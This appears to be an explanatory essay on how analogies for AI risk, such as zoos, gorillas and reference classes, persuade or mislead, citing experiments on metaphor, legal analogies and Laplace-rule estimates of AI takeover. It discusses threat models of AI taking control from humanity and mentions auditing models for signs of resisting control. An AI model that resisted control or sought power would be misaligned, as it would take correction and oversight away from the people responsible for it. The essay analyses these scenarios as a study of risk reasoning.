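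A serious objection to the comparisons with animals is that they leave out the possibility that a few people will use AI to rule everyone else. In a zoo run by AI, the AI is the keeper and all of humanity is on display, including the owners of the companies that built it. Yet Davidson thinks an extreme concentration of power in a few people's hands is far more likely than everyone losing power to well-aligned AI. The zoo analogy may also benefit AI companies, because a company that warns that its product might one day rule the world also suggests that the product is extremely good.

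The usual reply is that people can worry about both. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters do not expect AI to cause extinction but fear extreme concentration of power and mass manipulation. They also describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect whoever first builds superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They add that many experts hedge between the doctrines, so people evidently can take several of these dangers seriously at once. Some policies would also help with more than one of them. For example, an outside auditor with access to a company's most capable models could look for signs that the models resist control or that their owners are misusing them.

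People's attention is limited, though, so worrying about one danger could still leave less for another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

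This is good evidence that frightening stories don't distract the public, at least in the short term. It doesn't rule out distraction among legislators, who can debate only so many bills in a year, or among funders deciding which research to support. Parliamentary time and research budgets would now be better places to look for the effects of distraction.

### Metaphors that persuade without giving reasons

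A comparison might also change what people think without their noticing. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published experiments on this in 2011. Participants read a short report about rising crime in the imaginary city of Addison and then suggested what to do about it. In one experiment, the versions of the report differed by a single word.

| Opening of the report | Participants who suggested stronger law enforcement |
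|---|---|
| Crime is a *beast* ravaging the city | 71% |
| Crime is a *virus* ravaging the city | 54% |

The others mostly suggested social reforms, such as better education or less poverty. In another experiment, the researchers asked 485 participants which part of the report had influenced them most. Only 3% pointed to the metaphor, and most chose the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions. The metaphor had no detectable effect when it came at the end of the report, which suggests it worked by changing how people interpreted what they read after it.

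Gerard Steen and colleagues reported in 2014 that they could not find the effect in four follow-up experiments. They added a version of the report without either metaphor and, in two of the experiments, asked for people's views beforehand. Reading about crime made participants more favourable to enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had changed since their first studies, and that the effect reappeared when they accounted for this. If they are right, a metaphor can affect people's judgement, but modest changes in public opinion or experimental design can make the effect disappear.

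Metaphors may matter more in law, where they can determine which rules apply. If a court treats an AI system as a product, the manufacturer may be liable for its defects. If a government treats AI as a weapon, it may restrict exports. If lawyers treat AI as an agent, they may ask, as Kolt does, whether it owes its user loyalty. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies that people had used for AI. He argued that analogies influence technology policy at five stages, from how inventors think about a technology to how judges rule on it, and gave examples from the regulation of the internet. Maas warned against using analogies without reflection, but did not suggest that policymakers could do without them.

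A review like this can show that lawmakers used a metaphor, but showing that they would have decided differently without it is much harder. Experiments can test a metaphor's effect directly, at least on ordinary users. In a study published in 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with what they believed was an AI assistant, though a person was secretly operating it. The researchers described the assistant with metaphors, such as a toddler or an experienced butler, that suggested different levels of warmth and competence. Participants rated the assistant more favourably after using it when the metaphor had suggested low competence, probably because it then exceeded their expectations.

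The experiment shows that a metaphor can push people's judgement in the opposite direction to the one it suggests. Someone who hears that AI will be a zookeeper might therefore worry less when they use a chatbot that seems harmless.

In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues published a study of more than 12,000 metaphors for AI, collected from Americans over a year. The metaphors became warmer and more humanlike during that time, and helped predict how much people trusted AI and wanted to use it. But the study was not an experiment, so people may have chosen friendly metaphors because they already trusted AI. None of these studies tested comparisons with gorillas, zoos or pets.

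### Possibilities, assumptions and questions

Analogies are more reliable when they are used only to show that something is possible. *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives the example of an optimist who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good. Cigarettes might change the optimist's mind. Similarly, if someone says that a physically stronger species could never depend on a weaker one, gorillas are a counterexample because they depend on humans. The counterexample holds even if the person who chose it hoped to frighten people.

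Analogies can also expose assumptions. People often talk about aligning AI with human wishes as if the main difficulty were getting the AI to obey. In Conitzer's analogy, humans obey ants, but the ants still don't understand enough to ask for an antifungal. This makes it easier to see that obedience is of limited use when those giving the instructions don't know what to ask for. One of Barnett's critics argued that assumptions are easier to see in open comparisons than in technical-sounding arguments. If someone says that AI will be like a child, everyone can see what they are assuming, whereas someone who presents a supposedly neutral extrapolation may make the same assumption without stating it.

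Another reader suggested treating an analogy as the start of an investigation. For example, some people compare aligning AI to steering a rocket. Engineers know a lot about controlling rockets, so a researcher could ask which of the engineers' assumptions would also hold for an AI, though the comparison itself proves nothing about AI. The zoo studies are useful in the same way. The research on pacing in polar bears gives a reason to ask how an AI keeper would discover that it was meeting the wrong needs, even though nobody should expect people to pace as the bears do.

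Analogies are much worse for estimating probabilities. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, stories convey concrete risks well but predict the future badly, because most are too specific to be likely and have much simpler chains of cause and effect than real events. Forecasters often start with a *reference class* instead, a group of similar past cases, and count how often the outcome occurred. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI. He knew of no earlier attempt, largely because nothing like superhuman AI has existed. People have nonetheless compared its possible effects with those of human intelligence, corporations and today's most advanced AI systems.

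The choice of class can change the answer enormously. Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* gives a simple estimate of the chance that something will happen next time:

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of past cases and *s* is the number in which it happened. Suppose that AI is like a newly dominant species. There are seven other species of great ape, and conservationists class all of them as endangered or critically endangered. Now suppose that AI is like earlier technologies that transformed society. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of these in 2005, and none has taken control from humanity.

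| Reference class | Cases (*n*) | Bad outcomes (*s*) | Estimated chance for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other great apes under human dominance | 7 | 7 | 8 ÷ 9, or 89% |
| Transforming technologies | 24 | 0 | 1 ÷ 26, or 4% |

Neither figure is a forecast. The same species endangered all the apes, so they are not independent cases, and the technologies could not make plans. The formula also doesn't help us choose between the rows, because that choice depends on whether AI will be more like a species or a tool, which is what people disagree about. One of Barnett's readers called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and suggested that people who play it are still arguing by analogy.
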